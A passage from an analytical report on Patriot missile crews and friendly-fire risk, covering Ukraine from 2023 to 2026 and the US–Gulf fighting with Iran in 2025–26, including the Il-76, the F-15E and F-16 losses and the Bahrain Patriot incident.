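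Saudi crews may also have seen fewer ghost tracks because of how their batteries were laid out, even if the software had not changed. The ghost tracks Postol described arise only when similar radars operate close together, and Saudi Arabia spread its batteries among cities and bases across a much larger country than Iraq.

Israel had the opposite mix of traffic. Its crews fired far less often, but Syrian warplanes flew near the border, alongside Russian aircraft that Israel wanted to avoid hitting. An unidentified track could easily have been hostile, so the crews could not hold fire on every aircraft. Identification was therefore harder for them. One consequence was the wait of July 2018, when a possibly armed drone spent a quarter of an hour over Israel while officers established whose it was.

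## Patriot in Ukraine, 2023 to 2026

The US Army gave its first Ukrainian Patriot students a ten-week course, whereas an Israeli officer took at least 31 months to qualify for a Patriot crew on alert. The first batteries reached Ukraine in April 2023. Within weeks, according to Ukraine's air force, they shot down an enemy's crewed aircraft, which no American Patriot crew is known to have done by then.

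### Training at Fort Sill and in Europe

Weeks after promising Ukraine one Patriot battery, the Pentagon announced that it would train Ukrainian soldiers at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, according to Lopez's *Ukrainian Troops Headed to U.S. for Patriot Missile Training*. Sixty-five soldiers had finished by 30 March 2023, a Pentagon spokesman said, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon*. Roaten's *Ukraine conflict* puts the number at about 100, which may be how many the Pentagon first planned to train.

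The students worked at least ten hours a day, six days a week, according to MilitaryLeak's *First Ukrainian crew completes training on Patriot air defense missile system* (2023). That comes to 600 hours, only about a quarter less than the roughly 800 hours an American enlisted operator spends on the normal course (20 weeks at 40 hours a week). The Ukrainians saved more time by skipping the months that American soldiers then spend in a unit before they certify as a crew.

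Ukraine chose experienced soldiers for Patriot training. Many had operated the S-300, a Soviet-made long-range missile system, and they had spent a year at war, according to *Ukrainian soldiers near finish of Patriot missile training in Oklahoma* (Defense News, 2023). *Ukrainians a ‘Quick Study’ on Patriot System; U.S. Army Taking Notes* (Carberry) describes about 20 instructors, with nearly as many interpreters, teaching several courses in parallel. Some courses covered the air battle and others covered launchers, the radar or maintenance, so each soldier probably learned one part of the battery's work.

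The syllabus is not public, so it is hard to say what the Army left out. Instructors could skip much of the theory of layered air defence because the students already knew it. The commander of Fort Sill said the course concentrated on operating and maintaining the equipment. According to The Lowdown Blog's *Ukrainian soldiers in US master Patriot* (2023), the final exercise required students to set up the battery and fight a simulated threat within 45 minutes, the US Army's standard, two or three times a day. Reporters who visited do not mention practice at telling friendly jets from incoming missiles. Ukraine had no Western fighters at the time, so instructors may have seen little need for it.

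The students got some of the varied practice that Hawley wanted for American crews. They soon began designing their own scenarios based on Russian tactics they had faced, and they changed some of the crew positions. A senior Fort Sill official concluded that people with a solid foundation in missile defence can switch systems fairly easily, and that the Army might be able to train its own soldiers faster as it modernizes.

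That conclusion is reasonable for experienced operators but not for beginners. The Ukrainians had spent years gaining the expertise that a new American lieutenant lacks, so their success fits Hawley's argument that expertise takes time. The official also judged them before any had used Patriot in combat.

The same official told Carberry that Patriot gives operators much more help in deciding when and how to engage than they were used to. Operators who have made those decisions by hand may be better at noticing a doubtful recommendation, but they had only ten weeks to learn where Patriot's software tends to go wrong.

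The Fort Sill group then went to Europe, where they joined other Ukrainian crews and checked that the American, German and Dutch equipment worked together. Patriots were in Ukraine by the end of April, so the group probably spent no more than a month on this stage. More crews were training in Germany that November, according to Espreso's *Destroyed in 5 mins* (2023).

### Ambushes across the border

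On 13 May 2023, Russia lost several aircraft over its Bryansk region, which borders Ukraine. The Ukrainian air force's spokesman, Yuriy Ihnat, blamed Russian friendly fire and dismissed the idea that Ukraine had used Western missiles on Russian soil, according to OSW's *A black day for Russia’s air force. Day 446 of the war* (2023). In November, he said instead that Patriots had shot down a Su-34 bomber, a Su-35 fighter and three Mi-8 helicopters, two of them electronic warfare versions, all within five minutes, according to LB.ua's *Ihnat says Ukraine's Air Force shot down five Russian aircraft* (2023).

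Ihnat's two accounts contradict each other, so his word alone is weak evidence. The losses are well documented. Meduza's *Ukraine’s Air Force says responsible for downing of military aircraft* (2023) reports that the Russian newspaper Kommersant counted four aircraft lost with their crews, although Russian officials acknowledged only one helicopter. The War Zone's *Aircraft Downed Inside Russia By Patriot System* notes that the site had pointed out in July, four months before Ihnat's admission, that a Ukrainian air force video appeared to link a Patriot to the three helicopters. The evidence that a Patriot was used is good, but it comes mostly from Ukraine.

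Ukraine appears to have repeated the tactic. Babel's *NYT*, summarizing a February 2024 New York Times article, says Ukrainian forces moved a Patriot launcher close to the border and fired when a Russian aircraft came into range. It says they had used the technique since the previous spring.

An ambush of this kind avoids most of the difficulties of 2003. The crew chooses the time and expects a particular type of target, and few if any Ukrainian aircraft would be flying on the Russian side of the border. The crew can therefore identify a target largely by its location, as Israel did over the Golan Heights. These engagements show that Patriot can hit aircraft at long range in combat, but they provide little evidence of how well crews would recognize a friendly one.

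### The Il-76

On 24 January 2024, a Russian Il-76 military transport crashed near the village of Yablonovo in Russia's Belgorod region. Russia said the plane was carrying 65 Ukrainian prisoners of war to an exchange, with six crew members and three escorts, and that all 74 people died.

Russian and American officials have both said that a Patriot shot down the Il-76 near Belgorod. President Vladimir Putin said investigators had "definitively established" this, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Patriot Missile System Shot Down Russian Military Plane* (2024). Ukrainska Pravda's *NYT sources say Patriot missile was used to down Il-76 near Belgorod* (2024) reported that unnamed American officials had confirmed the use of a Patriot to The New York Times, whose sources said a European country had supplied the interceptor. Ukraine has not officially said who fired.

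It is less certain who was on board. *A year of silence* (2025), by the Ukrainian group Media Initiative for Human Rights, is the fullest public inquiry and draws on interviews with about four dozen witnesses and experts. The group would not conclude that prisoners had been on the aircraft. Russia had kept international experts away from the site, and Ukrainian investigators could not link the remains Russia returned to the crash. An aviation specialist at Delft University of Technology thought the aircraft's direction fitted a departure from Belgorod better than an arrival, which would make it unlikely that the aircraft was carrying prisoners to an exchange. But if it was hit at 4,000 metres, as Russia says, it could have turned as it fell.

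The group's own evidence nevertheless suggests that the prisoners were probably on the plane. Both sides confirm that they had planned a prisoner exchange for that day. A Russian broadcaster published 65 names within hours, and fellow prisoners had seen some of those men alive on 22 and 23 January. A Ukrainian who was on another Il-76 that morning recalled the guards shouting during the flight that Ukraine had shot down a plane full of prisoners. In November 2024, Russia returned 62 bodies that it may have recovered from the wreck, and by early January more than fifty had DNA matches.

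The main dispute is about what Ukraine knew. The Russian Investigative Committee says Ukraine's military intelligence and armed forces had been "reliably informed" that prisoners would reach the exchange point that day. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia never asked it to keep the airspace near Belgorod safe. Both statements could be true, because Ukraine could have known that prisoners would arrive at a border crossing without knowing which aircraft would carry them.

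Sources in the Ukrainian forces told the Media Initiative that air defence units near Kharkiv did not know about the exchange. They had intelligence that Il-76s were bringing S-300 missiles to Belgorod. The day before, a Russian attack that included S-300s had killed 11 people in Kharkiv. The local ceasefire covered only the crossing, which was in another region.

Andrii Yakovliev, a Ukrainian lawyer whom the group consulted, argues that a military transport is a lawful target unless the attacker knew, or could not have failed to know, that protected people were on board. There is too little public evidence about what Ukraine knew to apply this test with confidence. Yakovliev adds that the Third Geneva Convention forbids moving prisoners into a combat zone. He also suggests that Russia might have shot down the aircraft itself, which conflicts with the American officials' account.

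Both countries opened investigations, and Ukraine's human rights commissioner asked for the United Nations and the Red Cross to inspect the site, according to DW's *Ukraine updates*. A year later, Ukrainian prosecutors still would not disclose details of their criminal case.

This dispute concerns a lawful target rather than a misclassification like those of 2003. The crew apparently judged the track to be a Russian military transport, which it was. Neither better software nor an IFF query could have revealed the passengers. A warning from Russia might have protected them, but only if it identified the flight and reached the officer who could order the shot.

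### Keeping aircraft and missile batteries apart

Ukraine cannot treat every aircraft over its territory as Russian. It entered the war with roughly 80 fighters, about 40 ground-attack aircraft and the densest ground-based air defences in Europe after Russia's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

In the first week of the invasion, Ukraine had its aircraft and missile units operate at different times. Bronk, Reynolds and Watling (2022) report in *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence* that, after 3 March 2022, Ukraine had them operate in different areas instead because of friendly-fire incidents. They interviewed Ukrainian officers but deliberately left out the details of Ukrainian tactics, so the number of incidents is unknown.

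Under separation by time, missile crews hold fire while friendly aircraft are due to fly. This endangers a jet that returns late, takes off early, or flies on a schedule that never reached the battery. Separation by area gives fighters and missiles their own parts of the sky. A crew can then treat an aircraft in its area as probably hostile even when its radios are jammed. However, fighters and missiles cannot easily defend the same place together, and a pilot who chases a target across the boundary is no longer protected.

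In those first days, Russian missile units inside Ukraine had orders to assume that anything flying was Russian. The orders protected Russian pilots from their own side, but Bronk and colleagues list them among the limitations that let Ukrainian aircraft get through.

Ukraine does not publish its current flight corridors, IFF codes or rules for holding fire. Its Soviet-built jets probably cannot answer a Western IFF query unless technicians have fitted a suitable transponder. It is unclear whether Ukraine's Patriots and F-16s use the newer Mode 5.

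### The F-16 lost in August 2024

Ukraine's first F-16s arrived at the start of August 2024. On 26 August, one crashed during a Russian missile attack that was among the largest of the war, and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, died. He had reportedly shot down three missiles and a drone that day (Breaking Defense, 2024). The Ukrainian military said it had used F-16s together with missile units against the attack (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Ukrainian F-16 Crashes in Combat, Killing Pilot*).

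Mariana Bezuhla, the deputy head of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said that a Patriot had hit the jet because units had failed to coordinate. She cited unnamed sources and offered no evidence. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, accused her of defaming the service and discrediting American arms manufacturers. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he lost his post the same day and that the air force did not directly deny a Patriot hit.

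American and other Western officials gave conflicting accounts:

- On 30 August, a Western official who had been briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that there were signs of a Patriot hit, according to Charter 97's *NYT*.
- The next day, two senior US military officials told the same newspaper that friendly fire was probably not the cause. Ukrainska Pravda's *US says it's unlikely that Ukrainian F-16 fighter was downed* (2024) adds that investigators were considering a technical fault or pilot error.
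- The Telegraph reported that same day that early findings did point to a Patriot, according to The Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire*.
- An unnamed US official told The Wall Street Journal that pilot error was the likely cause, Kyiv Post reported.

Jillian Kay Melchior revived the claim in a Wall Street Journal opinion column in February 2025. Oliynyk (2025), in *WSJ*, summarizes her argument that a Patriot hit the F-16, probably because a data link was disabled. Melchior's sources said that the Patriots given to Ukraine could not use Link 16. Dariia Kaleniuk, a Ukrainian campaigner, told her that when the Patriots arrived, nobody expected Ukraine to receive F-16s, and that nobody corrected the problem once the West approved the jets. The Pentagon declined to discuss how it configures weapons for partners.

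Link 16 gives a crew a shared picture of the airspace, in which a friendly jet appears without an IFF query. Oliynyk misleadingly calls it a "friend and foe system". A battery without the link could still use IFF if it and the aircraft both had working equipment and matching codes. It could also phone or radio a headquarters, though probably not quickly enough during a large raid.

If a Patriot did hit the jet, it could have happened in at least two ways. The crew may have mistaken the F-16 for a cruise missile. A fighter closing on a cruise missile from behind flies in the same direction at a similar height and speed, and the two tracks may merge on the screen. Link 16 could have helped the crew tell them apart. Or the crew may have fired correctly at a Russian missile, and the interceptor's seeker may have found the F-16 instead, much as happened to the F/A-18 in 2003. A shared picture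 would prevent that only if the crew saw from it that a friendly jet was too close and held fire.

Public evidence does not show whether a Patriot hit the jet or the pilot made an error. The officials all spoke anonymously, and several had reasons to prefer one answer, since a Patriot hit would embarrass both Ukraine's air force and the American suppliers. Early reports of signs of a Patriot hit make friendly fire a serious possibility. Pilot error is also plausible, because the pilot was flying a new type of aircraft in its first weeks of combat, and a jet that attacks missiles at close range can fly into the debris.

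President Volodymyr Zelensky promised to disclose the causes of the F-16 crash once the investigation ended, according to Ukrinform's *SBI investigating circumstances of F-16 crash*. The State Bureau of Investigation, which handles crimes by officials and soldiers, later said that 11 expert examinations were under way, according to 112.ua's *F-16 Crash in Ukraine*. The bureau said it would determine the cause and any official's responsibility when they were finished. No conclusion appears to have followed by late 2026.

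### Western fighters and later losses

By summer 2026, F-16s and a smaller number of French Mirage 2000-5s formed the core of Ukraine's air force, and air defence was their most common mission. *Four Years On* (2026), an assessment by the British defence institute RUSI, describes several mass attacks a week. A typical attack begins with many hundreds of drones, followed by tens of cruise missiles and a third to half as many ballistic missiles. The F-16s alone had destroyed well over 2,500 drones.

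Jets and Patriots are now probably separated partly because they engage different targets. Guns, shoulder-fired missiles and interceptor drones near the border and the front destroy most of the attack drones that Ukraine shoots down. Fighters concentrate on cruise missiles when they can. Patriot and the French-Italian SAMP/T are Ukraine's only effective defence against ballistic missiles, and their interceptors are so scarce that commanders have good reason not to fire them at doubtful tracks. This lowers the risk to friendly aircraft but does not remove it, because drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles arrive close together, and fighters and batteries have to respond to the same raid.

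The Wall Street Journal's sources said in 2025 that work to fix the Link 16 problem was under way but gave no details. It is not publicly known whether Ukraine's Patriots now receive the F-16s' positions.

Ukraine continued to lose aircraft in 2026, but the available reports of three crashes that summer do not blame its own ground-based air defences:

- In June, a Su-24M crashed, possibly after hitting a bird, according to a Russian outlet, Москва 24's *Причиной июньского крушения Су-24 на Украине могло стать столкновение с птицей* (2026).
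- On 29 July, an F-16 pilot ejected after an emergency on board while intercepting Russian targets, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Во время боевого задания упал истребитель F-16, пилот катапультировался* (2026). The air force called this a preliminary finding.
- In August, a MiG-29 crashed. One version that investigators are considering is that a missile malfunctioned, according to Карп’як, in *ДБР про розслідування аварії МіГ-29 у серпні*. That may mean one of the jet's own weapons.

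The F-16 flown by Mes in 2024 is the only Ukrainian aircraft whose loss these reports link to a Patriot. But early explanations can change, as they did in this case, and a government at war has reasons not to disclose friendly fire.

### Comparing Ukraine with Iraq

Ukraine's sortie figures are secret, but its aircraft may have been exposed to Patriot far less than the coalition's were in Iraq. In a hypothetical example, at 30 sorties a day, Ukraine would have needed about three years and nine months, roughly as long as it has had Patriot, to reach the coalition's total of 41,000. If it had six batteries in service throughout, against the coalition's 60, its aircraft would have passed Patriot radars about a tenth as many times.

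At the 2003 error rate, the expected number of Patriot fratricides in this example is 0.2, and the chance of none is about 82 per cent (e^−0.2). A record with no fratricides would therefore be weak evidence that Patriot had become safer. If a Patriot did shoot down the F-16, that single loss would be five times the expected number, but at the 2003 rate, nearly one such war in five would still have at least one fratricide by chance.

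Ukraine's few batteries, like Saudi Arabia's dispersed ones, are also less likely to create the ghost tracks that Postol described. But Ukrainian crews have a harder task than the Americans had. Bronk and colleagues report that Russian fighters regularly fire real anti-radiation missiles at Ukrainian radars. A crew that doubts such a track may therefore lose its battery. The criteria that the British board wanted to narrow for Iraq would have to be broader in Ukraine, which would increase the risk to any friendly jet that dives towards the radar.

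The war in Ukraine is Patriot's longest test so far in the harder kind of war that the Defense Science Board wanted it to prepare for. But Ukrainian crews follow their own rules, trained differently, and may lack a data link that American batteries have. Even a confirmed Patriot hit on the F-16 would therefore not show that the US Army's reforms had failed.

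## US and Gulf Patriot crews in the fighting with Iran, 2025 and 2026

American Patriot crews fought Iranian missiles at an air base in Qatar in June 2025 and across the Gulf in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The 2026 war resembles the 2003 invasion of Iraq more closely than any fighting in between, because American and allied batteries were again under missile attack while many friendly aircraft were flying. On the third day of the 2026 war, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, though the weapon was almost certainly not a Patriot.

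### Al Udeid, June 2025

On 23 June 2025, after American strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. Trevithick (2025), in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, reports that American and Qatari Patriot units defended the base together. The Pentagon called their response the largest single salvo of Patriot interceptors ever. At least one missile still reached the base, though Trevithick calls the Iranian barrage relatively small.

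Three days later, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters at a Pentagon briefing that about 44 American soldiers had stayed to protect the base. The oldest was a 28-year-old captain, and the youngest was a 21-year-old private with less than two years in the Army. Caine asked the reporters to imagine a lieutenant in his mid-twenties, serving as tactical director, who had about two minutes to succeed or fail.

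Bertuccelli estimates that a crew needs 50 to 100 seconds to detect one missile, verify it and prepare an interceptor. Two minutes is therefore enough for one missile, but too short for a crew to work through a barrage one missile at a time. The crews at Al Udeid probably approved shots in groups or relied heavily on the system's recommendations. It is not publicly known which operating mode they used, or whether the lieutenant needed anyone's permission to fire.

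As in the Saudi battle over Jazan, the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft was probably low. The battle at Al Udeid is therefore good evidence that a small, young crew can run a fast missile battle, but little evidence of how such a crew would handle a doubtful track.

### Missiles, drones and friendly aircraft in 2026

The 2026 war, which the United States called Operation Epic Fury, began as a joint American and Israeli campaign. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026) puts the American force in the region at more than 50,000. A ceasefire followed on 7 April, but hostilities continued, and in December US forces were still blockading Iranian ports.

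Iran attacked American bases and the Gulf states with ballistic missiles, drones and some crewed aircraft. There is no public count of Patriot engagements by country or type of target. *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, from the American watchdog group POGO, notes that the government has said little and that most of what outsiders know comes from open sources. The Pentagon estimated that it had used $22.3 billion worth of munitions by 29 June, but that figure covers every type of weapon. Student research papers listed in Air University's *Epic Fury* describe rapid depletion of several types of interceptor, including Patriot's PAC-3 MSE.

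The sky was crowded. Four days into the war, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM) said that 200 fighters had taken part and conducted 2,000 strikes. At the peak, military transports were also flying 30 to 40 missions a day into the region. Unlike the crews in Iraq in 2003, crews in the Gulf also had to look for enemy aircraft. In the first week of March, a Qatari F-15QA shot down two Iranian Su-24 attack jets on their way to Al Udeid, according to *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026).

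In March, Iran damaged an E-3 Sentry on the ground at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The E-3, an AWACS radar aircraft, is one of the best independent sources for identifying aircraft. The Air Force has few E-3s, and losing one leaves Patriot crews more dependent on their own radars, which was part of the problem in 2003. Nobody has linked the damage to a mistaken engagement.

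Public sources do not show how commanders divided the authority to fire. US doctrine would let batteries decide whether to engage ballistic missiles while a higher commander kept the decision on aircraft, but allied crews may have followed their own national rules. According to the Inspector General, the United States had built a network of air defences with its regional partners before the war. Bahrain, for example, opened a joint command centre with the Americans in 2024 at one of its new Patriot bases. Such a centre could pass on the positions of friendly aircraft, but no public account describes how well this worked under attack.

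American crews probably approved launches themselves, since the Army had stopped using automatic mode by August 2026, but it is unclear whether it had stopped before the heaviest fighting in March.

### What shot down the three F-15Es

Three F-15E Strike Eagles went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026. All six crew members ejected and survived. That day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to mistaken fire by "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. The statement did not name the weapon.

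The term "air defences" covers fighters as well as ground-based missiles. Newdick reports an early rumour that a ground-based system such as Patriot was responsible, but the evidence soon pointed to a fighter.

By 3 March, people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and no longer considered a surface-to-air missile the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with the initial findings, that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The defence news site TWZ relayed that account and found it consistent with the damage to one of the aircraft.

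The physical evidence supports those sources. One video shows an F-15E spinning towards the ground with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. Another shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. Nobody has authenticated the second video, but Newdick considers it genuine and thinks the weapon was probably a Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six aviators suggested a shot from behind by a missile with a fairly small warhead. The Patriot missiles that hit two aircraft in 2003 killed everyone aboard.

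Later accounts have added little. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the jets. The Congressional Research Service's October list records only that friendly fire destroyed them over Kuwait. According to an article on the commentary site Defense Opinion, Kuwaiti air defence operators mistook the F-15Es for Iranian attackers on a cluttered radar picture and engaged them. This seems to contradict the F/A-18 reports, but both accounts could be partly right if ground controllers misidentified the jets and sent the fighter after them.

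A fighter therefore very likely shot down all three aircraft. The evidence for this comes from anonymous officials and images, because neither government has published its findings. No good source attributes the losses to a Patriot.

### How the F-15Es came to look hostile

The former Air Force pilot said a pilot on an air defence mission should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, move in and identify it by eye. It is unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Even if they were off, he said, that alone would not justify an attack on aircraft that showed no hostile intent.

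The engagement apparently took place in daylight and within visual range, which makes the mistake harder to explain than either of the Patriot mistakes in 2003, when the crews saw symbols on a screen. If one pilot fired all three missiles, he had three chances to notice what he was shooting at. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that an accidental launch might explain one loss but not three. His best explanation, which he found barely plausible, was that ground controllers had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and that the pilot then "[saw] what he wanted to see". Newdick suggests that the pilot may have mistaken the F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s. Another fighter pilot suggested that the attack could have been deliberate, but that idea is based mainly on how strange the mistake was.

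An earlier visual check failed in 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

Kuwaiti forces were also under great strain that morning. On 1 March, a jet-powered Iranian Shahed drone had evaded the defences at Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers, according to a later US Army investigation reported in Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). Kuwait's defence ministry said its forces had confronted several hostile targets around dawn on 2 March. After a drone gets through, crews see the next unidentified aircraft as more dangerous and holding fire as the greater risk. This probably contributed to the mistake, though that is an inference from the timing.

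Who authorized the shots is also unknown. Kuwait said the two countries had taken "joint technical measures" after the incident but did not describe them. In September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the public still had no full explanation of the misidentification.

The F-15E case is a warning about relying on human judgment as the final safeguard. If the reports are right, a trained pilot who could see his targets made the kind of error that the Army hopes Patriot crews will catch from inside a van. The case is not evidence against the Army's changes to Patriot, because the weapon, the crew and the chain of command were all different.

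### The explosion over Bahrain

A US Patriot crew was probably involved in a different kind of accident a week later. Before dawn on 9 March, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood of Sitra, an island in Bahrain, injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. CENTCOM said an Iranian drone had hit a residential area. On 21 March, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved and said it had intercepted a drone there (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Bahrain cites Patriot interception March 9 Iranian drone incident*). The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters investigation of the incident, based on the work of academic researchers.

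*Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, by Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, concludes with "moderate-to-high confidence" that the interceptor came from an American battery near Riffa. Patriots had been at that site since at least 2009, while Bahrain began receiving its own only in 2024. The site also looks like other American ones, with unpaved roads and no permanent buildings, whereas Bahrain's two Patriot bases have paved roads, munitions bunkers and mosques.

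The researchers reconstructed the flight from a video filmed near the battery. The interceptor flew low to the north-west and disappeared behind a building, and a flash followed 1.3 seconds later. The top of the building was 2.0 degrees above horizontal from the camera. Depending on which launcher fired it, the interceptor was then 5,400 to 6,100 metres away. Multiplying those distances by the tangent of 2.0 degrees puts it roughly 190 to 210 metres above the camera. Adding the camera's elevation of about 40 metres, and a few metres for the curve of the earth, puts it about 230 to 255 metres above sea level.

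At an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 kilometres per second, it would have travelled another 1,400 to 1,700 metres before the flash. The damaged area lay 1,000 to 1,700 metres beyond where it disappeared, so it was probably over the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion.

The damage also fits a Patriot better than a drone. It was spread over several streets and there was no crater, which suggests an explosion in the air, whereas a Shahed-136 normally explodes on impact. Fragments struck a house about 120 metres farther along the interceptor's path, and the older PAC-2 interceptor carries an 84-kilogram warhead that scatters metal fragments. The researchers found no drone debris.

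They considered four explanations. The last column of the table infers what each would mean for the crew's decision.

| Explanation | The researchers' judgment | What it would mean for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| The crew fired two interceptors at a real target and the second malfunctioned | Most plausible, because the first left a steep trail and the second flew low | The decision may have been sound and the missile at fault |
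| The interceptor hit a low-flying drone over the homes | Less convincing without drone debris; this is Bahrain's version | The crew identified the target correctly but accepted a high risk to civilians |
| The crew fired at a false radar return | Possible, but they cite no direct evidence | The crew accepted a false track, as in the F/A-18 case |
| The interceptor missed and the drone exploded over the homes | Unlikely, because it requires several coincidences | The interceptor did not cause the damage |

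The third explanation would matter most for the post-2003 reforms, because removing false tracks was one of the main purposes of PDB-8. The evidence favours a malfunction. Only the battery's recorded data could settle the question, and the US military has not released them.

Lewis and colleagues call a deliberate shot at such a low target over homes irresponsible and out of keeping with earlier American practice. That criticism would not apply if the missile malfunctioned. In either case, the incident was not fratricide, because the victims were civilians in Mahazza and no friendly forces were hit. A malfunction would also show a limit of operator consent, since a crew can approve a reasonable shot but cannot control a missile that fails seconds after launch.

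### The F-16 lost in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks on merchant ships and American forces. The pilot ejected, and rescuers recovered him in good condition. Two days later, CENTCOM announced a preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran's armed forces had said the other aircraft was also an F-16. CENTCOM did not name its type, and the full investigation continues.

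Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet. On the same day as CENTCOM's announcement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" for any engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units. Anyone comparing future incidents with those of 2003 will need to search for both terms.

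The F-16 was the fifth American jet in two years that friendly forces had reportedly shot down in the Middle East. In December 2024, the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18F returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for a threat and shot it down. The three F-15Es followed in March 2026. On the available evidence, a ship's missile hit the F/A-18F and other aircraft shot down the remaining four jets.

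None of these accounts describes an American Patriot crew shooting down a friendly aircraft, and the public record contains no confirmed case since 2 April 2003, but that record has gaps. The Congressional Research Service lists 81 American aircraft, including drones, as lost or damaged in the war with Iran, but it relies on open sources and warns that secrecy and disputed attribution may change the count. At least 45 of the 81 are MQ-9 Reaper drones, and the list does not give a cause for each loss. There is no evidence that a Patriot shot down a friendly drone, but it could have happened without the public learning of it, although a hit on a crewed aircraft would be much harder to conceal.

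### Strain on the Patriot force

In July 2025, eight months before the war, the Army's vice chief of staff, General James Mingus, called Patriot the service's "most stressed force element". The Army had 15 Patriot battalions, 14 of them available and one undergoing a major modernization. Three belonged to the Indo-Pacific command and one to the European command, and the Army kept the rest for use where needed. Two more battalions in the United States were only for training.

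Mingus said that one battalion had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days, so it must have arrived in about February 2024. However, Trevithick says the battalion that helped to defend Al Udeid had moved from the Indo-Pacific earlier in 2025, which would make its deployment less than half as long. Either two battalions were involved or one of the descriptions is wrong, so the 500-day figure may not apply to the crews who fought at Al Udeid.

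The public evidence does not show how such deployments affect a crew's skill. They might help in some ways, because soldiers who stay with the same crew on alert for more than a year work together for longer than many crews at home and learn what normal traffic in the region looks like. But most of those hours are uneventful, and watching a quiet screen is poor practice for judging an ambiguous track unless someone also runs demanding exercises. Five hundred days is nearly twice the 270 that the gunnery programme allowed for reaching its top certificate, so a soldier could spend the equivalent of a full training cycle on alert.

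Long deployments may also drive experienced operators out of the Army or into other jobs. Mingus gave no retention figures, and no published data compare crews' performance before and after a long tour. The closest evidence is from 2012, when the Army moved skilled operators into units about to deploy. The crews they left behind were visibly weaker in the PDB-7 test.

The Army plans to respond mainly by adding three Patriot battalions and a fourth for the defence of Guam, which would enlarge the force by about a quarter. A battalion has three to five firing batteries, and each battery is supposed to have two main crews, so the Army would need roughly 24 to 40 more crews. Their leaders and trainers would have to come largely from existing units, so the expansion could spread experienced soldiers more thinly in its first years, though it should eventually shorten deployments.

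Mingus also expects a new radar with all-round coverage, together with the IBCS network, to make 15 battalions as useful as 30, because commanders could split batteries and disperse them. That would protect more places with the same number of soldiers, but it would also put small teams at isolated sites, where a broken data link could leave them as cut off as the battery that shot down the Tornado.
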